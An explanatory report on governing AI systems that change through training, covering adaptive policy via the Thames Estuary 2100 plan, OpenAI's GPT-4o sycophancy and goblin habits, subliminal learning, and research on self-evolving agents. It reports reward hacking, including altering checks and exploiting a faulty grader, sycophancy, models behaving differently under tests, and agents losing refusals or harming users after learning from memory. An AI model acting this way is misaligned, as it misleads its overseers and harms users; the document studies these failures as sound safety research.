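# Governing AI systems that change through training

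## How AI systems change and what deep uncertainty means for the rules

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or coding assistant gets most of its behaviour from training and only a little from rules programmers wrote. Its core is a model, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many billions. During training, the developer gives the model examples or tasks and changes the weights in small steps to improve its outputs by some measure. The developer does not choose the resulting behaviour line by line, and learns much of what the model can and will do only by trying it out.

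Rules for AI rely heavily on tests. A company may promise to release a model only if tests show that it gives no useful help with some dangerous task. A regulator may approve a medical program based on its measured accuracy. Both decisions assume that the test result will still describe the system people later use. But AI systems change during training, when developers release new versions, and increasingly while people use them. Governing them requires a way to find out when an old result no longer describes the current system, and a way to revise the rule or safeguard when that happens.

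### Train, freeze, test, release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the life of today's large language models (the models behind chatbots) in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After training a model, the developer freezes it, which means they stop changing its weights. Testers evaluate this fixed copy at one point in time, giving it questions and tasks and recording, for instance, how often it refuses to write malicious software. The developer then releases the same copy, and conversations with users don't change its weights.

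Freezing a model's weights allows a test result to carry over to later use. Suppose a government institute finds in March that a model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If people in June use a model with the same weights and set-up, the finding applies as well as it did in March. This assurance is limited because a test covers only a small sample of what people may ask, and a frozen model can surprise its testers on the first day after release. Freezing removes errors caused by a mismatch between the tested and released systems, but other sources of error remain.

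For the rest, developers rely on monitoring, which means observing a system repeatedly or continuously during training or use. For example, they may read samples of conversations or run automatic checks on outputs. When they find a harmful change, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, which means replacing the changed system with an earlier version.

### Three occasions of change

An AI model starts changing well before anyone outside the company sees it. A training run updates the model's weights many thousands of times, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A test of one checkpoint may be a poor guide to a copy saved two weeks later. If developers test only the final copy, any problems they find will come too late to change the course of training.

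Reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, is a particular reason to examine the intermediate steps of training. The model produces outputs, a person or another program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a coding model that is scored on whether a program passes a set of checks may learn to alter the checks instead of fixing the program. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Because the score still rises, a developer who tracks only the score will mistake reward hacking for progress.

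Existing rules handle change most easily when it comes as the release of a new version. The developer collects feedback, trains a successor, tests it and swaps it in, so the change has a date and someone who decides on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats an evaluation as valid until the next such update, when testers must start again. It also concedes that outsiders know little about how often companies update their models. A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, and a user or regulator who goes by the name will then rely on a test of a different model.

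The remaining kind of change happens after release, without a new version. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call this continual learning in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* and classify it by where the change occurs.

An AI system's behavior can change through its context, the text available to the model in a single session. In a long conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the twentieth reply depends on the nineteen exchanges before it, so the system may behave differently at the end of an afternoon than it did at the start. The effect disappears when the session closes.

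Stored memory lasts longer. The system can write to a file or database and read from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. This lets an assistant remember a user's preferences from one week to the next. It also lets an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps) save instructions for a job and follow them the next time.

In the remaining case, the weights themselves change in response to what the system encounters in use. One example is test-time training, in which a model makes small adjustments to its weights using the material it is working on. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that learning in context and in memory is already widely used, while changing weights after release is still being researched. A January 2026 publication from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise reported that continual learning had not arrived at scale in the most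 advanced models, and suggested that this was some way off.

The two groups use "continual learning" differently. The Oxford essay reserves the term for changes in weights and excludes memory, arguing that a system that recalls a user's name has only looked it up. The wider sense, which includes memory, is more useful for rule-making. An assistant that has gathered six months of notes is in a state that nobody tested, even if its weights have not changed. Since each user's notes differ, one released model becomes many slightly different systems. Nobody can re-test all of them after every change, which is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study both a single copy of a system and how its behaviour might change over time.

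The narrower sense does mark a real difference in how developers can repair damage. If a stored document leads a system astray, the developer can delete it. If the system has absorbed a harmful pattern into its weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to remove that pattern reliably. The developer can still roll the whole model back, but then loses anything useful it has learned since. Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so new learning could overwrite it too.

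The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. Some object when it refuses a request, and most of these objections come from legitimate users, such as security professionals or programmers in a hurry. The assistant learns from this pattern and refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. This thought experiment is not evidence about any actual product, but it shows how ordinary use can cause drift, a change in behaviour away from what was tested.

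### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Rule-makers could cope with a lot of change in AI systems if it were predictable. An insurer does not know which customers will die this year, but it can estimate from long records how many will, and set its premiums to match. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of calculable risk from uncertainty, and decision analysts have since identified a form of uncertainty that is especially hard to resolve, called deep uncertainty.

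*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes how the main forces in a system interact, what probabilities to give its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, the field's professional association, adds that decisions made under deep uncertainty are often spread over time and interact with the system.

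Each part of the definition applies to AI. Specialists disagree about how a given kind of training will change a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. They have no long record from which to estimate the likelihood of a serious failure. Even with such a record, a hospital, a software company and a security agency would weigh a missed benefit against a rare disaster quite differently. Some questions about AI are not deeply uncertain. Ordinary statistics can estimate how often a frozen model misreads a certain type of scan, provided that next year's scans resemble this year's. That estimate may no longer hold if the system or its surroundings change in ways the sample did not cover.

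Treating deep uncertainty as ordinary risk can be expensive. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, several studies forecast its passenger numbers, but most of them did not account for low-cost airlines or for ferries cutting their prices in response. Twenty years later, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. More careful arithmetic would not have helped, because the error came from these omissions.

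One way to handle deep uncertainty is to choose a policy that does tolerably well in every future on a list. This works as long as the list is complete, but it can be wasteful because it requires protection now against futures that may never come. The alternative is an adaptive policy, which policymakers design from the start to change. They adopt a first policy that suits present knowledge and choose indicators, which are quantities they watch to learn whether the policy still fits. For some indicators they set a trigger, a value or event at which someone must take an action agreed in advance, and they prepare that action early enough to carry it out. They also schedule general reviews.

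For an AI model, the indicator might be the share of dangerous requests it refuses, measured each week on fresh examples. The trigger might be a fall below 98 per cent, and the prepared action might be a rollback within a day, which requires the developer to have kept the earlier version in working order. (The figures are invented.) This trigger deals with a failure that somebody foresaw, while the scheduled review is meant to catch other problems, including the wrong threshold or the wrong indicator.

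### A worked example: the Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Flood planners have used this method for longer than anyone in AI, and London's plan for the tidal Thames is a full-scale example. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, took 30 years to plan and build after the floods of 1953. It works with some 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The walls upstream of the barrier hold back the daily high tides, and operators close the gates when forecasters expect the water to top those walls.

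Rising seas threaten this arrangement in two ways. A storm tide may one day be too high for the barrier. Long before that, ordinary high tides will come over the upstream walls more often, and operators will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the gates less reliable. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, chose to build in stages, timed according to how the sea actually changes, rather than build at once for the worst forecast.

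Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, set out the procedure while the plan was still in preparation. For every force that drives flood risk the planners choose an indicator that they can measure, such as mean sea level. For every indicator they find the threshold at which the present defences stop being good enough, and list the works that could restore protection. They then estimate the lead time, meaning the years that those works need for planning and construction. By extending the measured trend they forecast when the indicator will reach the threshold, and they count back from there:

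*decision date = forecast date of reaching the threshold − lead time*

Because the forecast is a range, a prudent planner uses its early end, which makes the decision date even earlier. A trigger set at the threshold itself would be useless, because the city would still be decades away from a new barrier on the day the water reached the top of the wall.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring review for the plan's first ten years, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the operation of the barrier, the number of people and buildings behind the defences, and public attitudes to flooding. The agency checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. It uses a limit of 50 barrier closures a year on average, whereas Ramsbottom and Reeder had used 70, so the planners have revised their estimate of how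 many closures the barrier can handle as well as their estimate of sea level.

The closures also show that an indicator can be hard to use when it varies widely from year to year. In most years the operators closed the gates five times or fewer, but between mid-2013 and mid-2014 they closed them 50 times. A trigger tied to the count in a single year would have gone off in 2014 and then stopped. The Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in closures over the whole record up to 2021. It therefore uses the projected height of the spring tides, which changes far more steadily, to estimate when the average number of closures will reach the limit. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the mean sea level rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018.

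At the first check on the plan, the planners found the estuary developing broadly as predicted and left the plan and its timetable unchanged (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). They did change the plan in the ten-year revision (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

| Step | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
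| Planning time allowed for that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The planners moved the date for choosing the barrier's successor ten years earlier because they concluded that planning and approval would take longer than they had assumed. The barrier's own deadline had not changed, and they had learned nothing new about the sea that would explain the move. People who run an adaptive policy need to monitor how quickly their own institutions act, as well as the thing they govern.

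The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* keeps seven options for the barrier open, including an upgrade of the present structure and new barriers at two sites downstream. Four of them have nearly equal costs and benefits, so an early choice would gain little. Keeping the options open has a drawback, because land along the estuary is scarce and the agency needs rights to the land for every option until the choice is made. The plan fixes the required height of each wall at each stage and lets only the dates move, so a wall built early will still be the right height.

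Despite all this care, the plan has run into trouble. According to the local news site Greenwich Wire (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior officials expected to need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because operators were using the gates more often than anticipated. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the decision may be due almost immediately. The plan allows 30 years between the choice and a working barrier, so a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The officials are unnamed, and the agency's guidance of December 2025 still gave 2070. If the officials are right, a plan that many regard as a model of its kind may already be late for its largest decision.

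### Where AI is harder than a river

The Thames planners know roughly how fast their problem moves, because the tide record goes back more than a century. Even after the rate of sea-level rise more than doubled, they still had decades left, and nobody expects the sea to fall. There is no such record of how readily a model refuses dangerous requests, and a single update can change that overnight. The direction of change is also uncertain. Pacchiardi and colleagues list systems that lose their safeguards as they learn, systems that get better at one task and worse at others, and systems in which getting better at one skill unexpectedly improves an unrelated one. They also warn that small differences in what a system experiences might grow into large differences in behaviour, in which case forecasts would fail beyond a certain horizon, as weather forecasts do. They say that only experiments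 can settle whether present systems are like this.

The Thames method counts back from the date when a threshold is forecast to be reached, so it can't be used when the rate of change is unknown and there is no forecast date. Rule-makers can still shorten the revision lag, which is the time between the discovery of a change and a new rule or safeguard taking effect, and keep stopgaps such as rollback ready for that interval.

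The other difficulty is that testing an AI system can change how it behaves, whereas a tide gauge does not affect the tide. The system receives tests as input and may come to treat them differently from ordinary requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a model that has learned to recognise the formal phrasing and systematic probing typical of safety tests, and that behaves more cautiously when it meets them. Its test results would then be accurate for its behaviour under test but misleading about its behaviour elsewhere. More frequent testing could make this worse in a system that learns from everything it meets, because it would also learn from the tests. Samples of everyday use are harder for a model to recognise as tests because they consist of ordinary requests. But if a developer then trains the model on the results from those samples, the model may learn to produce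 good results, which would no longer be a reliable indicator of its behaviour.

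## Two habits that spread through OpenAI's model updates

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. A year later the company explained why several of its newer models kept mentioning goblins. Both habits grew out of rewards in training, and testing didn't stop the release in either case. OpenAI removed the flattery within days by restoring an earlier version. The goblin mentions lasted longer because a new model was already in training when the company found their cause.

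### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update involves two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning to train it toward answers that score well on a combination of reward signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Developers often test many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

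The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes favour an answer that agrees with them.

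A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weighting can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins. If user approval makes up 30 per cent of the score, the totals are:

*frank answer: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68*

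*flattering answer: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69*

The flattering answer now wins by a hair, and reinforcement learning applies that small preference again and again.

Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides complimenting users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

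### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline, on prepared questions without any users. These tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

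The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers were better.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model before launch. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good measurements, and it released the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

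The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users may have had the flattering model for up to five days.

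On 2 May OpenAI announced changes to its release process. It would treat hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, because it had not announced the April update in advance. These changes directly address the mistakes of April, but OpenAI set no score at which a launch must stop. In adaptive policy terms, it added an indicator without a trigger, so a future decision could again depend on how much weight managers give to a tester's unease.

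### How the goblins spread

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. When staff examined the model's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

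Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time an internal analysis found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt, and the creature words were concentrated in one called "Nerdy", which was prompted to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

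OpenAI had used a dedicated reward signal to train its models to follow the Nerdy prompt. To check that signal, staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher. The preference was widespread, although nobody had intended it, but the percentage does not measure how large the advantage was in each dataset.

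This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions came from other settings, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The company concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. That caution is justified, because something else could have raised both rates. A firmer test would be to train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

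Transfer between settings is plausible because the same weights produce the answers in all of them. OpenAI adds a second route, through training data, and together they form a loop:

1. The Nerdy reward gives playful answers a high score.
2. Some of these answers contain a creature word, and training makes the word more likely along with the playfulness.
3. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
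4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on the examples makes the word more likely still, and the model's new answers can supply further examples.

From the fourth step onwards, the habit no longer depends on the reward. The creature word appears in examples of good answers, so the model learns to reproduce it like any other feature of those examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

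Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread between settings by experiment. They trained two small models to mention goblins while a fixed system prompt stood in front of every example, and then counted goblins under that prompt and under others. They also did this with flattery, reward hacking and short reasoning. Their measure of how well a habit stays in its place is:

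*narrowness = rate of the habit under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts*

When they trained one of the models under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 39 per cent under the others, a narrowness of about 17 percentage points. After training under a playful persona, the gap was about 62 points, so the goblins mostly stayed where they belonged. Across 120 trained models, habits tended to spread further the more the training prompt's persona resembled the model's default one. (The researchers compared personas by the model's internal activity; the average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.)

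If larger models behave the same way, a reward confined to a playful persona will not necessarily spread far by itself. But earlier training can widen the spread. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no special prompt, then taught it a flattery habit under other prompts. The flattery was less confined than before, with an average narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Companies train their models in many stages, so the results of testing how far one reward spreads may not hold for a model with a different training history. The experiment only partly reproduces what happened at OpenAI, because the small models learned to mention goblins from examples and not from a reward.

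### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting for users to choose.

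OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning creatures as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Retraining the model would have meant redoing completed work, so the company instead added an instruction to Codex that told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This changed the model's context but not its weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention creatures again.

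Outsiders found the workaround before OpenAI explained it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, users noticed that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. On 28 April the blogger Willison (2026) quoted the workaround, an instruction from Codex, and OpenAI published its account the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* dates the discovery to within about a week of the model's release.

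### What OpenAI could undo

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Some testers felt the model was slightly off before release | Complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar style, then a word count |
| Time to an explanation | About a week, and still tentative | About four months from the first count to the end of Nerdy |
| Remedy | New system prompt, then rollback | Nerdy and its reward removed, data filtered, instruction added to Codex |
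| What remained | Conversations that users had already had | The habit in GPT-5.5's weights |

OpenAI could reverse the flattery before it understood the cause because the flattery arrived with a single update. The habit of mentioning goblins built up over several releases, so there was no obvious version to return to. Rolling back from GPT-5.5 would also have taken away the new model's improvements, which was too much to give up to fix a minor habit.

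The two cases also differ in the source of the revision lag. With GPT-4o, the lag was the time staff needed to replace one model with another. With the goblins, OpenAI could correct the reward and data once it knew the cause, but the correction could fully help only models that had not yet trained on the uncorrected versions. A long training run therefore has the same effect as the planning time for a flood barrier, because a developer who waits until a problem is serious may find that the next model already has it.

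### Traits that a word filter can miss

OpenAI could filter the goblins out of its data because they appeared in plain text. Experiments with other models suggest that filtering would not always be enough. Researchers use the term "subliminal learning" for the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a "teacher" model that was fond of owls produced sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers became fond of owls too. The researchers' own summary, *Subliminal learning*, reports that the effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model.

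In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait survives repeated copying. They taught a small model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, removed every output that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this until they had ten generations. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the owl-trained models mentioned owls in all of their answers, the first generation of copies in 55.6 per cent, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never did so in 300 answers. The rate of decline may not be typical, since the team chose two of its three starting models because a large share of their outputs passed the filter.

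The same experiment showed that testing behaviour alone can miss a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every question.

More careful filtering may not solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of other texts, and the effect was about as strong when the texts contradicted the preference (18.1 percentage points) as when they were unrelated to it (19.1 points). *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that developers cannot reliably trace such a trait to particular training examples and remove them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests keeping records of which model produced which data, and testing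 that model directly.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the training of large commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. According to Vo and colleagues' description of its results, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Others have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the company does not disclose the service's method. Subliminal learning is not needed to explain the goblins in GPT-5.5, because the words appeared explicitly in its training data.

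### From goblins to dangerous habits

The goblin loop could also spread a harmful habit, and Zhao and colleagues found that a more serious one can spread between settings in the same way. They trained a small model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model wrote its own test and the test ran without an error. The model had never exploited this fault before training. Afterwards it did so in 49.8 per cent of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

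They also found a way to prevent this, at least in the small model. During training they added a penalty whenever the model's behaviour under its default prompt moved away from the original model's. Cheating fell to 0.2 per cent or less under every prompt they tried, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. Developers don't need to know in advance which bad habit to look for, so the method would have been useful to OpenAI in 2025. Spread can also be desirable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, studies whether the effects of rewarding good behaviour carry over to situations outside training.

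The goblins are much weaker evidence about how often a dangerous habit would reach the public. Before GPT-5.1, OpenAI had no particular reason to train its models against creature words or to test for them. It does train models to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs tests that can block a release. Those defences would catch some dangerous habits, but the flattery is a reason not to rely on them too much. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

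Known cases are also likely to be the ones that were easiest to notice. The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. Other leaks might appear as a small change in how often a model uses a tool or how confident it sounds. It guesses that such leaks are much more common than the ones people notice. The goblin case can't confirm that, because it doesn't show how many habits went unnoticed. But even with a word as conspicuous as "goblin", OpenAI first counted its uses only because one researcher had seen a few and asked colleagues to look.

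## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and weights

OpenAI's staff chose when to train each new version of their models, and they could search the training data once they suspected a problem. Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving agents, now change themselves between tasks using what they learned from the last one, and the change can take effect before any developer has looked at it. Since 2025, several groups have measured how these changes affect an agent's safety. Safety usually gets worse, but the measured losses range from under two percentage points to 45, and some reflect greater skill rather than less caution.

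### One change, step by step

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, describe an agent at step *t* by the four parts of it that can change:

*Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)*

Θ stands for the model's weights, M for its memory, T for its tools and saved skills, and W for its workflow, meaning the order in which it carries out steps or passes work to other agents. One round of change goes like this:

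1. The agent carries out a task, which leaves a record of its actions.
2. It receives feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating.
3. From the record and the feedback it proposes a set of candidate updates, Δₜ.
4. It scores each candidate for usefulness and checks it against any conditions on safety and permission.
5. It selects one candidate, δₜ, or decides to change nothing.
6. It commits the selected update through an update procedure U, which produces the agent that will face the next task: *Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ)*.

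In a hypothetical case, a customer complains to a shoe shop's AI agent on Monday and demands a refund for boots he has worn for a year. The agent pays, and he gives it five stars. It then considers two notes for its memory: "This customer was pleased with a refund" and "Refunds lead to high ratings". The second scores higher because it seems to apply to more future conversations, so the agent stores it. A filter for harmful text would let the note through because it contains nothing offensive. On Tuesday, another customer asks when her parcel will arrive, and the agent retrieves the note and offers her a refund she didn't ask for. Test results from Monday morning no longer describe the agent's behavior, even though its weights haven't changed.

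Chen and colleagues argue that safety has to hold both when the agent commits an update and when it later acts on that update. The note was a fair record of one conversation and did damage only when the agent applied it to every conversation. They add that a high score is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorize wider use.

### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which something similar to the refund story happened. They introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that unintentionally leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour, and they looked for it in each of the four parts of an agent.

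To study changes in weights, the researchers compared models that others had already self-trained with the original versions. In one self-training method, Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. Every self-trained model scored lower on safety than the model it started from. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero on two small models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

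Shao and colleagues also examined SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing and trains on tasks it sets itself. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. In one example, the trained agent was more dangerous to its user because it was more competent. The user asked it to type a question into a website that was really a phishing page. Before self-training, the agent clicked on the text box and got stuck, so it never reached the dangerous button. After self-training, it was able to press the button. Shao and colleagues also describe harmful instructions that the original agent explicitly refused and the trained one carried out, which show a loss of caution more clearly.

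The largest drop in refusals came from changes to memory. A coding agent worked through a set of software repair problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The team then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with the strategies in its context. It had refused nearly all such requests before, but now refused little more than half. Attacks succeeded in about a fifth of cases, so roughly a quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

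To test changes to workflow, the team let a search procedure rearrange another coding agent over 20 iterations, with good performance as the only goal. The agent initially wrote a single answer, but by the end of the search it wrote three independent answers and picked one. This seemingly harmless change was risky because the picking step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request tends to be the most harmful. In one case, the agent picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

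| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Weights (SEAgent) | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |

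The remedies in the table are single instructions. One was for the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, and another was to pay attention to safety in the picking step. For weights, the team gave one Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. The instructions didn't bring the agents back to their original levels either.

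The tool experiments had no baseline for comparison, so they provide little evidence of change over time, since a model could have written careless code from the start. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first built a tool, for example to unpack an archive, and later reused it where a flaw could do damage, for example on an archive crafted to overwrite a system file. The second task went wrong in 65.5 per cent of cases on average across eight models, from 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent with GPT-4o. The team also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent once its instructions told it to check for safety. These are serious weaknesses in agents that build or collect their own tools.

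Shao and colleagues tested the refund problem in two ways. They first gave seven models 40 short histories of agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. The models took an action that worked against the user or the business in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Telling the models to treat memories as references cut this average to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment can't show how often such histories arise in practice.

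They then let a simulated service agent build its own history over 100 conversations and tested it on ten questions after every tenth. It behaved steadily until the sixtieth conversation, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was only one simulated agent tested on few questions, but the pattern matters for monitoring because anyone who extrapolated from the first 50 conversations would have forecast no trouble. The slow decline under self-training would have given some warning.

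*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, objects that the 2025 study compares agents before and after they evolve without showing that evolution caused particular failures, rather than chance or some other factor. Two studies from 2026 have designs that partly address this objection.

### What harmless experience does

The idea that harmless training can weaken refusals is older than self-evolving agents. Qi and colleagues had found it in chatbots that developers fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples among them. Shao and colleagues then saw the same effect when a model generated its own training data and that data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In April 2026 Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, reported it in agents whose weights had not changed at all. (This is a different group from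 the Zhao and colleagues who trained small models to mention goblins.)

The agents learned only by storing lessons from past tasks and retrieving the three most relevant for each new one. Some worked on websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, and others did chores in a simulated household. Every task they learned from was harmless. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of those tasks that an agent carries out. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several sizes of Qwen3.

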